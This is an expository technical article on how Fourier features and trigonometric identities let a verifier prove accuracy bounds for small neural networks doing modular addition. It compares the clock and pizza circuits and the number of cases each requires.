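# Fourier features and case reduction in proofs about modular arithmetic networks

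## Modular addition networks and what a proof about them must show

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. To add two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p-1, we compute a + b and subtract p if the result is p or more. With p = 59, 20 + 30 gives 50 and 40 + 30 gives 11. Small neural networks learn this operation without error, and their learned weights are orderly enough for people to read. The weights place each number on a few circles, so that adding a number corresponds to rotating around them.

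Mechanistic interpretability tries to read a network's algorithm off its weights, and modular addition is one of its best-understood cases. That makes modular addition a good place to ask whether such understanding has a measurable benefit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing understanding by whether it lets someone guarantee a network's accuracy with less work than running the network on every input. For modular addition, that understanding consists of trigonometry, and the question is how much work it saves.

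### The task and the network

The network receives each input number as a one-hot vector. For the number a, this is a list of p entries with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else, so the vector doesn't represent the number's size or show that 7 is next to 8. The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The margin on a pair (a, b) is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The network is right on a pair exactly when the margin is positive.

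One formula describes the whole computation:

logit(a, b, c) = Σ_i u_i(c) · ReLU( e_i(a) + e_i(b) )

Multiplying a weight matrix by a one-hot vector selects one column, so e_i(a) is the number stored for neuron i and input a. For each hidden neuron i, the network adds e_i(a) and e_i(b) and applies the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with 0. It then multiplies the result by u_i(c), the weight connecting neuron i to answer c, and adds up these products over all hidden neurons.

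*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains exactly this network. The running example here, with p = 59 and 512 neurons, comes from *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). That paper nominally uses a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, but fixes its attention at 1/2. This leaves the formula above plus a skip connection that carries the input around the neurons. In most of the 151 networks trained for the paper, the skip connection accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula for multiplication in finite groups, where x times y may differ from y times x. It therefore gives the left and right inputs separate weights. It also adds a bias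 for each answer.

The ReLU is the only nonlinear part, and the task is impossible without it. The logit would then be the sum of a term that depends on a and c and a term that depends on b and c. Averaged over all pairs, the correct answer's logit would equal the average logit of all p answers, so it could not be the largest for every pair. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the identity function in a trained network with p = 23, accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, about the 1 in 23 expected from random guessing. The ReLU also makes a proof hard because, unlike the linear parts of the network, it does not generally map a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs.

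These networks became a test case because of grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. On division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a network's weights to find out what happens in between. Their transformer added modulo 113, was trained on 30% of the pairs and generalized after about 10,000 passes through them. Its attention varies with the inputs, so the formula above describes it only in part. They found a trigonometric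 algorithm in the weights and identified three phases of training. The network first memorizes the training data, then forms the general circuit, then loses the memorized part as weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero, removes it. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase.

### Fourier features

The algorithm works with waves. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w_k = 2πk/p. As a runs from 0 up to p, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) complete exactly k cycles, so they are back at their starting values when the count wraps round. Any function of a whatsoever, which is to say any list of p numbers, is a sum of such waves. For odd p,

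f(a) = A_0 + Σ_k [ A_k cos(w_k a) + B_k sin(w_k a) ], with k from 1 to (p-1)/2.

The frequencies stop at (p-1)/2 because frequency p-k gives the same cosine as frequency k at every whole number, and the same sine with its sign flipped. That leaves one constant, (p-1)/2 cosines and (p-1)/2 sines, which makes p waves for p numbers. With p = 5, the waves are the constant and the cosine and sine of 72a and 144a degrees. The waves are perpendicular as vectors, so a single dot product gives each coefficient, and the squared length of f is the sum of the squared lengths of its waves. One can therefore calculate the exact share of a neuron's weights that belongs to each frequency. The cosine and sine of one frequency also combine into a single shifted cosine, r_k cos(w_k a + φ_k), with amplitude r_k and phase φ_k.

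Since every list of numbers is a sum of waves, it is no discovery that a network's weights are one too. The discovery lies in how few waves suffice. Compare a function that equals 1 at one input a_0 and 0 at all others, the sort of entry that makes up a lookup table. Written in waves it is

f(a) = (1/p) · ( 1 + 2 Σ_k cos(w_k (a - a_0)) ),

with every frequency present in equal strength. A network that had merely stored its answers would have no reason to prefer some frequencies to others.

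Trained networks rely on only a few of the available frequencies. Of the 56 frequencies available at p = 113, the embedding that Nanda and colleagues examined had noticeable size at six, and the later layers used five of those, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22, out of 29 available, and most of their other networks have three to five. For most neurons in the main network, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance of the ReLU's input and more than 98% of the variance of its outgoing weights. A Fourier feature is a direction in the weights or activations that varies with the input as a cosine or sine of one frequency.

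Not every setup produces a short list of key frequencies. He et al. trained a network with 512 neurons on all pairs at p = 23, with none held back for testing. Each neuron still settled on a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. The single frequency per neuron therefore seems to hold more consistently across setups than the short list does.

Recent theory partly explains it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, express the leading terms of the training gradient using statistics of the data. For modular addition these statistics are cyclic shifts, which move every entry of a list the same number of places, wrapping around at the end. The Fourier transform turns a cyclic shift into separate multiplications, one per frequency, so the frequencies develop almost independently. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies then compete inside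 each neuron, and the one that comes to dominate starts out large and with its input and output phases nearly aligned. Neither account holds for every network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a case in which training a single neuron on the task does not lead it to a single frequency. Training usually produces the Fourier form, but a proof cannot assume it and has to examine the weights of the particular network.

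### Verifiers and untrusted explanations

Wu and colleagues cast that examination as a program. A verifier V reads the network's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number. Write α(θ) for the true accuracy, the fraction of the p² input pairs on which the correct answer has the highest logit. The verifier is sound if

V(θ, π) ≤ α(θ) for all weights θ and every explanation π.

The number it returns is then an accuracy bound, meaning that the true accuracy may be higher but never lower. A bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy α(θ). Gross and colleagues, whose test case was small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers, measure tightness as the bound divided by the true accuracy. A bound is vacuous if it is 0, or so close to 0 that it rules nothing out.

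Two trivial verifiers mark the extremes. The first always returns 0, which is a sound lower bound because accuracy cannot be negative, and it requires no computation. The second uses brute force, ignoring the explanation and running the network on every pair to find the exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. A compact proof falls between them, giving an informative bound with less work than brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of networks, notes a tradeoff between tightness and compactness, because a shorter check usually has to allow for possibilities that a longer one would exclude.

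Gross and colleagues divide the proof into two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, which people write once, that for any network of the given shape, a program's output cannot exceed the network's accuracy. The second is the record of one run of that program on the weights in question. The argument is much shorter than the record, so they measure the proof's length by the length of the run, and "compact" means "quick to compute".

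Soundness must hold for every explanation π, including false ones. Wu and colleagues require this because, if the verifier accepted π without checking it, π could be just the claim "the accuracy is 100%". The verifier would then return 1 even for a network with random weights, and the guarantee would be worthless.

An untrusted explanation can still save work, as a proposed factorization does. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors, and the check works no matter who proposed them. For a modular addition network, π might list a frequency and a phase for each neuron. The verifier uses this list to decide what to compute from the weights. If the list assigns frequency 18 to a neuron whose weights follow frequency 12, the verifier finds a large mismatch and the bound drops. A bad explanation can therefore loosen the bound but never push it above the true value.

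The bound thus also tests the explanation. A tight bound from a short computation is strong evidence that the explanation describes the network. A vacuous bound is weaker evidence against it, because the verifier may contain a needlessly loose estimate. Wu and colleagues concede that this may have happened with a verifier they built from an earlier explanation of group networks.

### What brute force costs

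The network with p = 59 and 512 neurons has 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs. Each pair has 59 candidate answers, which makes 205,379 combinations of pair and answer, each with its own logit. Every logit is a sum over 512 neurons, so computing all the logits from the neurons takes 205,379 × 512 = 105,154,048 multiply-adds. The earlier additions and ReLUs add a few million more operations. With m neurons, the number of operations grows in proportion to m·p³.

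An ordinary computer can do the 105 million multiply-adds that brute force requires in well under a second, so nobody needs a compact proof to learn how accurate such a network is. Yip and colleagues trained theirs until it answered all 3,481 pairs correctly. Researchers study this setting because they can run both brute force and a compact proof, then compare the computation each takes and check the proof's bound against the true accuracy. In larger settings that comparison soon becomes impossible. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force on a transformer that picks the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations. They say they chose their own toy task for a similar reason, as the simplest case for asking whether one can reason formally about a network with less computation than brute force.

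The formula contains 59 × 512 weights e_i(a) and as many weights u_i(c), 60,416 in total. Reading each weight once is roughly the least a verifier can do to check a proof, and it takes about 1,700 times fewer steps than brute force. Yip and colleagues aim for this minimum with a check whose running time is proportional to the number of parameters.

Researchers don't yet know whether compact proofs can be extended to networks of practical size. So far, they have written each proof by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive such proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations at many layers into one shared set of features. The resulting bounds are somewhat informative for a single layer but vacuous for the whole model, a small one that writes children's stories.

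### The two parts of the proof

No trained network follows its explanation exactly. For example, a theorem about perfect cosines does not apply to a neuron that is only 96% frequency 12. The verifier therefore uses the explanation to build an idealized network, whose weights follow the claimed circuit exactly, and proves the theorem about that network instead. The residue is the trained weights minus the idealized weights. To cover the trained network, the proof combines a lower bound on the idealized network's margin for each input pair with an upper bound on how much the correct answer's lead over any wrong answer can shrink when the trained weights replace the idealized ones.

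Suppose the idealized network's margin on some pair is at least 10, and the residue lowers the correct answer's logit by at most 3 and raises any wrong answer's logit by at most 4. The trained network's margin on that pair is then at least 3, so its answer is correct. The verifier counts the pairs that pass this test and divides by p² to get a lower bound on accuracy. It counts every other pair as an error, even if the trained network gets it right, so the bound is sound but can be lower than the true accuracy.

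If done naively, each part ranges over every combination of a, b and c, and Wu and colleagues point out that each then takes as much computation as brute force, up to a constant factor. The regularity of the idealized network reduces the computation for the margin. If its logits are sums of terms cos(w_k(a+b-c)), for example, they depend only on a+b-c, so one case, meaning a single check by the verifier, covers a whole set of inputs. The residue lacks this regularity because it is whatever the circuit leaves out, so the verifier has to use worst-case bounds on how the leftover weights combine.

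Wu and colleagues complete both parts and obtain an accuracy bound for group multiplication. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues bound only the error from treating the ReLU layer's output as an exact trigonometric formula.

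## How trigonometric identities reduce all input pairs to one difference

The circuit in a modular addition network represents each input by waves, multiplies the waves of a by the waves of b, and compares the products with the waves of each candidate answer c. When the waves are perfect, two trigonometric identities describe these steps exactly, and the logits depend on a, b and c only through a + b - c. At p = 59, a verifier can therefore find the idealized network's margin on all 3,481 pairs by computing 29 short sums.

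### Adding the inputs by rotation

For a key frequency k, the number a corresponds to the point at angle w_k a on the unit circle. The point's coordinates are cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), the two Fourier features that the first layer supplies. Adding b should rotate this point by a further w_k b.

To see what the turn does to the coordinates, write α for w_k a and β for w_k b. A rotation by β takes the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (-sin β, cos β). The point (cos α, sin α) is cos α times the first plus sin α times the second, and rotation preserves such combinations, so it lands on

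(cos α cos β - sin α sin β, sin α cos β + cos α sin β).

It also lands at the angle α + β, which is w_k(a+b). Equating the coordinates gives the two identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β - sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The wrap-around needs no extra step. With p = 59, 40 + 30 = 70, and the correct answer is 11. These numbers differ by 59, which changes the angle by 59 w_k = 2πk, or k full turns, and so leaves its sine and cosine unchanged.

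Every term on the right multiplies a sinusoid in a by a sinusoid in b. A layer that only adds cannot form such products, so the network's nonlinear parts must form them. The idealized network has the exact products, whereas ReLU neurons approximate them through a sum that behaves like an integral.

### Comparing the sum with each answer

For a candidate answer c, the output layer takes the dot product of the point for a + b with the point for c:

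cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a+b-c)).

This is the first identity again, now with α = w_k(a+b) and β = -w_k c. For a given c, the numbers cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step is linear. Adding up the key frequencies, each with a positive weight A_k, gives the clock logits:

logit(a, b, c) = Σ_k A_k cos(w_k(a+b-c)).

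The clock circuit is named after the hand of a clock, which adds hours by adding angles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts it with the pizza circuit, which adds the points for a and b as vectors. Each term in the pizza circuit's logits has an extra factor of |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|.

### One margin for every pair

Write d for a + b - c, taken modulo p. The correct answer has d = 0, where every cosine equals 1 and the logit is the sum of the weights A_k. A wrong answer has some other d. Now fix a pair (a, b) and let c run through all p answers. Then d runs through all p values, once each. Every pair therefore has the same list of logits in a different order, and every pair has the same margin:

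margin = min over d ≠ 0 of Σ_k A_k (1 - cos(w_k d)).

At p = 59, the 205,379 combinations of pair and answer reduce to 59 values of d, of which 58 are nonzero. Because cos(-x) = cos(x), d and 59 - d give the same sum, which leaves 29 nonzero values to check. The verifier treats each value as one case, which covers two wrong answers for each of the 3,481 pairs, or 6,962 combinations. With four key frequencies, the whole check adds up 29 × 4 = 116 terms, while brute force needs about 105 million multiply-adds.

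Reducing the 58 cases to 29 requires the waves to line up exactly. If an idealized network kept a small phase error, with terms cos(w_k d + φ_k), the sum would generally differ between d and -d, and the verifier would have to check all 58.

For a prime p, the margin can be shown to be positive without calculating it. The cosine cos(w_k d) equals 1 only if k·d is a multiple of p, and since p is prime and does not divide k, p must divide d. Each term 1 - cos(w_k d) is therefore positive at every nonzero d, and an idealized clock network answers every pair correctly. The verifier still needs the size of the margin to compare it with the residue. Since the idealized margin is the same for all pairs, a verifier that also used a single worst-case residue for all pairs would return an accuracy bound of either 100% or 0%. An intermediate bound requires residue bounds that differ from pair to pair.

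### The margin at p = 59

Give the weight 1 to each key frequency of the main network of Yip and colleagues (12, 18, 21 and 22), so that the correct answer's logit is 4. Among the 29 values of d, the sum of the terms 1 - cos(w_k d) is smallest at d = 19:

| Frequency k | 19k modulo 59 | cos(w_k · 19) | 1 - cos(w_k · 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51, or -8 | 0.659 | 0.341 |
| 18 | 47, or -12 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
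| 21 | 45, or -14 | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| 22 | 5 | 0.862 | 0.138 |
| Sum | | 1.89 | 2.11 |

The margin is therefore about 2.11. On the pair (20, 30), whose answer is 50, the closest competitors are 31 and 10, which correspond to d = 19 and d = 40. On the pair (40, 30), whose answer is 11, they are 51 and 30. The next smallest gaps are 2.26 at d = 3 and 2.38 at d = 14, and the largest is 6.60 at d = 18.

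The value 2.11 is an example of what the idealized half of the proof produces, and it shows how little work that half takes. It doesn't guarantee anything about the trained network, because that network's frequencies have unequal weights and its logits partly follow the pizza form.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Frequency 12 alone gives the correct answer the highest logit on every pair, but only by about 0.0057. Since 12 × 5 = 60, the wave at d = 5 has gone once around the circle and 1/59 of a turn further. Its cosine there is cos(2π/59), or about 0.9943, compared with 1 at d = 0.

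No other single frequency does better, because for a prime p the values of cos(w_k d) over all d are the same p numbers for every nonzero k, in a different order. Each frequency therefore has its own near miss, which for p = 59 is within 1/59 of a full turn. It occurs at d = 23 for frequency 18, d = 14 for frequency 21 and d = 8 for frequency 22. The gap between the cosine at the near miss and the maximum of 1 shrinks roughly as 2π²/p², and at p = 113 it is 0.0015.

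Several frequencies together help because their near misses fall at different places. At d = 5, where frequency 12 contributes almost nothing, the other three contribute 1.99, 0.81 and 0.34. Adding the frequencies one at a time gives these margins:

- 12 alone: 0.0057
- 12 and 18: 0.073, at d = 10
- 12, 18 and 21: 0.55, at d = 20
- all four: 2.11, at d = 19

Little of this growth comes from the added weight. A single frequency with weight 4 would have a margin of 0.023, about 93 times smaller than the margin of the four frequencies together.

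Nanda and colleagues also explain their network's use of several frequencies at p = 113 as constructive interference. At d = 8, the cosine for frequency 14 is 0.998, nearly as high as at the correct answer, but the cosine for frequency 35 is -0.990. At d = 16, the cosines for both frequencies are high, at 0.994 and 0.961, and a third frequency, 52, is needed to lower the sum.

The margin per unit of weight also has an upper limit, however many frequencies are used. Over the 58 nonzero values of d, the cosines of any one frequency add up to -1, so 1 - cos(w_k d) averages 59/58. The smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap, so four frequencies of weight 1 have a margin of at most 4.07. Using all 29 frequencies with equal weights reaches the limit exactly. Their cosines add up to -1/2 at every nonzero d, so all wrong answers tie, and with weights of 1 the margin is 29.5. This is 1.017 per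 unit of weight, compared with 0.53 for the four frequencies of the example and 0.0057 for one.

### Evidence that trained networks have this form

The derivation describes a network that someone could build by hand. Nanda and colleagues worked backward from the logits of their trained transformer, which had p = 113 and five key frequencies, and found that training had produced something close to this network.

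The last stage of their network is a matrix that maps 512 neurons to 113 logits. If the proposed circuit is right, this matrix should contain only the cosine and sine of c at the five key frequencies, ten directions in all. When they replaced the matrix with its best approximation of that form, the leftover part had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the output layer consists almost entirely of these waves of c.

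The next step was to project the neuron activations onto those ten directions. If the neurons carry cos(w_k(a+b)), the products cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b) should appear with equal and opposite coefficients. The coefficients were 44.6 and -43.6 for frequency 14, and 60.5 and -65.5 for frequency 52. A single multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)) explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each direction.

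Finally, they fitted the clock formula to the logits. The formula has five free coefficients, one per key frequency, and it explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ = 1,442,897 logits. The network's loss is lower when it gives more probability to the right answer. Replacing the real logits with the fitted ones lowered the loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits outside the formula was slightly harmful on average.

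Interventions also supported this. Keeping only the ten directions of the neuron activations halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. The fit was less complete for single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, terms in one frequency, with at most two waves multiplied together, explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, had three or four key frequencies each and similarly good fits. The weights on these frequencies were far from equal, and in one network the strongest frequency had more than three times the coefficient of the weakest.

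This evidence suggests which idealized network to build for a proof, but the proof still needs a bound on the residue. A figure like 95% of variance is an average over all logits, so the remaining 5% could be concentrated on a few pairs and change their answers. The fits were also obtained by brute force.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports the same form in a transformer that learns to multiply modulo a prime p. Every nonzero number modulo p is a power of one suitable number g, so multiplying g^α by g^β means adding the exponents α and β modulo p - 1. When the inputs are reordered by exponent, the embedding has four peaks, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, and 496 of 512 neurons have more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency. In the ordinary order, no neuron does. The reduction to one difference therefore carries over, with exponents in place of the numbers. However, p - 1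 is even, and so not prime. The even frequencies 2, 8 and 56 have the same values at any two exponents that differ by (p-1)/2, and only frequency 47 separates them.

### How many frequencies a network needs

One frequency is enough for a prime modulus p if the correct answer only has to score highest. Wang and colleagues prove this for networks with ReLU neurons. Each neuron has perfect cosine weights with random phases at a prescribed nonzero frequency, which may be the same for all neurons. The probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. This argument needs on the order of p⁴ neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, because the random errors of D neurons average out at a rate of 1/√D, while the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest is of order 1/p² with one frequency.

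A more useful question is how many frequencies give a margin that is a fixed share of the total weight. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus suffices. They write n for the modulus, since their result is meant for composite numbers too. They assume that every neuron follows a single frequency and that the neurons of each frequency jointly produce a clean cosine peaking at the right answer. They also assume that all m frequencies have the same weight and that training picks them at random. For a chosen share δ and probability ρ, both between 0 and 1, their theorem says that if

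m > (2 ln n - 2 ln(2 - 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) - 1),

then with probability at least ρ the margin exceeds δm.

The argument treats the near misses geometrically. At a given difference d, let x_j be the fraction of a turn by which the j-th wave misses a full turn. For small x_j, 1 - cos(2πx_j) is about 2π²x_j², so the whole gap is about 2π²(x_1² + ... + x_m²). That is 2π² times the squared distance of the point (x_1, ..., x_m) from the origin. The gap is smaller than δm only if the point lies in a ball of radius √(δm/2π²). As the frequencies are random, the chance of this is about the volume of the ball, which for large m is roughly (eδ/π)^(m/2). There are about n/2 differences to worry about, so the chance that any of them fails is at most

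(n/2) · (eδ/π)^(m/2).

The first factor grows in proportion to n, while the second shrinks exponentially in the number of frequencies m, as long as δ is below π/e. The product therefore stays small if m grows in proportion to ln n. With ρ = 1/2 and δ = π/e³ (about 0.156), the condition becomes m > ln n. For n = 59, this requires at least five frequencies.

As a proof, this has a gap that the paper partly acknowledges when it describes the calculation as a heuristic. The quadratic approximation is poor for waves far from a full turn. It also errs in the unsafe direction, because 1 - cos x is never larger than x²/2, so the estimated gap is never smaller than the true one. The conclusion survives, though. For a prime n and frequencies drawn independently from 1 to n - 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, shows without the approximation that

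m ≥ 2 ln((n-1)/(2 - 2ρ)) / (1-δ)²

frequencies are enough. The growth is still logarithmic, but the constant is worse. At n = 59, with the same ρ and δ, it asks for 12 frequencies instead of five. Both conditions are sufficient and neither is necessary. The four frequencies of the worked example have a margin of 0.53 per unit of weight, well above 0.156.

McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on different moduli and counting the frequencies they learned. The fully connected networks covered moduli from 3 to 4,999 and the transformers from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that the scaling has nearly the same constants for the transformer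 architectures associated with clock and with pizza circuits.

These counts show what training tends to produce, not how many frequencies suffice. For the fully connected networks, the weight decay also fell from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest, and the learning rate fell too, so some of the trend could come from those settings. McCracken and colleagues found networks with a single frequency only rarely, at the extremes of the training settings they searched.

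The logarithmic rule fails for one common kind of network, which has one-hot inputs, a single hidden layer and no separate embedding. These networks learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, as in He and colleagues' example at p = 23. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same outcome for a generalized form of modular addition, with the neurons spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

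A theorem of Morwani and colleagues makes the full set of frequencies less surprising. As restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), it concerns two-layer networks that square the neuron inputs instead of applying a ReLU. If such a network has at least 4(p-1) neurons and the largest possible margin, every frequency appears in at least one neuron. This agrees with the calculation above, where equal weights on all frequencies reach the ceiling exactly.

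The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the frequencies of networks trained at p = 31 by the strength of their first-layer weights and counts how many of the strongest are needed to recover 95% of the test accuracy. Of the 15 available frequencies, networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, need 6.7 on average, and networks trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC need 9.3. Both averages are well above ln 31, which is about 3.4. These counts depend on the 95% threshold, so they are not quite comparable with the numbers of key frequencies in other papers, but they suggest that no formula in the modulus alone will predict the number.

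A verifier doesn't need such a formula, because the explanation lists the frequencies. A long list also adds little computation at this stage. With all 29 frequencies at p = 59, computing the margin takes 29 × 29 = 841 terms, still a tiny fraction of the work of brute force. A network with few frequencies is easier to describe, but one that spreads the same total weight evenly over all the frequencies gives the proof a larger margin to cover the residue.

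### Circular number features in a language model

Features of this kind also occur in a model not trained specifically for modular addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. It computes the sum using circular features with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which would be the frequencies 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 for a modulus of 100. The short periods seem to help separate the right answer from its neighbors, as using several frequencies does above. Neighboring numbers are almost indistinguishable on the circle of period 100 but opposite each other on the circle of period 2, and when the researchers switched off the two neurons for period 2, probability moved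 from the right answer to its neighbors. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the others in that layer left it at 86%. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers through them, and they call their explanation incomplete for that reason in a plain-language account, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The study proves no accuracy bound. Its evidence comes from running the model on prompts and intervening in its activations, and it doesn't explain how the model turns the sum into a month, which any guarantee about the final answer would have to cover.

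## The pizza algorithm: a second quantity the proof must track

With clock logits, every input pair has the same margin, because the logits depend only on d = a + b - c. The network in the running example instead adds the two inputs with equal weight before the first nonlinear step, so the strength of each frequency depends on how far apart a and b lie on that frequency's circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this circuit and names it the pizza algorithm. To cover it, a verifier has to track e = a - b modulo p as well as d, which raises the number of cases from 29 to 870 at p = 59.

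### Averaging two points on a circle

The pizza algorithm starts as the clock does, with a at angle w_k a on the unit circle and b at angle w_k b. The network then averages the two points. Write m for the mean angle w_k(a+b)/2 and h for half the difference, w_k(a-b)/2, so that the points lie at angles m + h and m - h. The addition identities give

cos(m + h) + cos(m - h) = 2 cos h cos m

sin(m + h) + sin(m - h) = 2 cos h sin m.

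The midpoint is therefore cos h · (cos m, sin m). It lies on the line through the center at angle m, at a distance |cos h| from the center. If a = b, the midpoint is on the circle. If the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the center and has no direction.

The angle m is half of w_k(a+b), and it is ambiguous by half a turn. When cos h is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center from the direction m. Wrapping causes the same problem, since a + b and a + b - 59 give the same answer mod 59, but their mean angles differ by πk, which is half a turn for odd k. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because half a turn becomes a full turn. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on a single line through the center, and the region nearest to that line is a pair of opposite wedges, like pizza slices.

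The ReLU neurons do the doubling. Zhong and colleagues illustrate it with the approximation cos 2t ≈ |cos t| - |sin t|, which is off by at most 0.17. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, the approximation gives

|cos h cos m| - |cos h sin m| = |cos h| (|cos m| - |sin m|) ≈ |cos h| cos 2m.

The factor |cos h| survives because shrinking the input of an absolute value shrinks its output by the same proportion. Trained networks double the angle more accurately, with a sum over many neurons that approximates an integral. The output layer then compares the result with each answer c as in the clock circuit, which gives the pizza logits:

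logit(a, b, c) = Σ_k A_k |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b-c)).

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers at p = 59, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. They reduced the embedding to one circle at a time. For each of the three main circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. With a single circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a - b. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not vary with a - b.

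### Counting the cases again

Each pair (a, b) has a single value of e, and its margin is

margin(e) = min over d ≠ 0 of Σ_k A_k |cos(w_k e/2)| (1 - cos(w_k d)).

The new factor is the same for e and -e, and adding 59 to e doesn't change it. This leaves 30 values of e, from 0 to 29. Combining them with the 29 values of d gives 870 cases. Each case with e ≠ 0 covers 118 pairs and two wrong answers for each pair.

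With four key frequencies, the verifier adds up 870 × 4 = 3,480 terms, still far fewer than brute force requires. The number of cases grows quadratically with p in the pizza form, which needs (p²-1)/4, but only linearly in the clock form, which needs (p-1)/2. For a network with 512 neurons and four key frequencies, checking the pizza cases takes less time than reading the 1,024p weights until p is about 1,000, and more time after that.

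For an odd prime p, no two inputs are exactly opposite each other on any circle, so every factor is positive. An idealized pizza network with positive weights A_k therefore answers every pair correctly, but some of its margins are small. In the earlier equal-weight example with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, setting e = 27 puts the two inputs 29/59 of a turn apart on the circle of frequency 12. They are almost opposite, and the factor is 0.027. The other three factors are 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98. At d = 19, which had the smallest gap under the clock form, the gap between the correct and the wrong logit falls from 2.11 to 0.98.

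That is not yet the margin at e = 27. At d = 3, the gap falls from 2.26 to 0.44 because frequency 12 supplied 1.77 of it. Losing a frequency changes which wrong answer comes closest, so the verifier can't find the worst d once and reuse it for every e.

Each key frequency nearly disappears at one value of e: frequency 12 at 27, frequency 18 at 18, frequency 21 at 7 and frequency 22 at 4. The smallest margin among all 870 cases is 0.34, at e = 4 and d = 20, because ruling out d = 20 depends mostly on frequency 22, which nearly disappears at e = 4.

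With pizza logits, the margin is below 1 for 15 of the 30 values of e. Suppose a verifier could show only that the residue shrinks the correct answer's lead by at most 1 on any pair. This would guarantee 100% accuracy with clock logits, whose margin is 2.11, but only 49% with pizza logits, where it would certify 1,711 of the 3,481 pairs. Because the pizza margin varies, a single residue bound for all pairs can certify some pairs but not others, which is impossible under the clock form.

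### The secondary frequency

Trained networks have a remedy for the weak cases. Yip and colleagues noticed it because the clock formula fitted the logits of their main network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The network has constant attention, so its logits should have the pizza form. They then split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and looked only at what the absolute-value half contributes to the logits. The pizza formula fitted that contribution better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula. So the absolute-value half runs the pizza algorithm, and the linear half changes the result.

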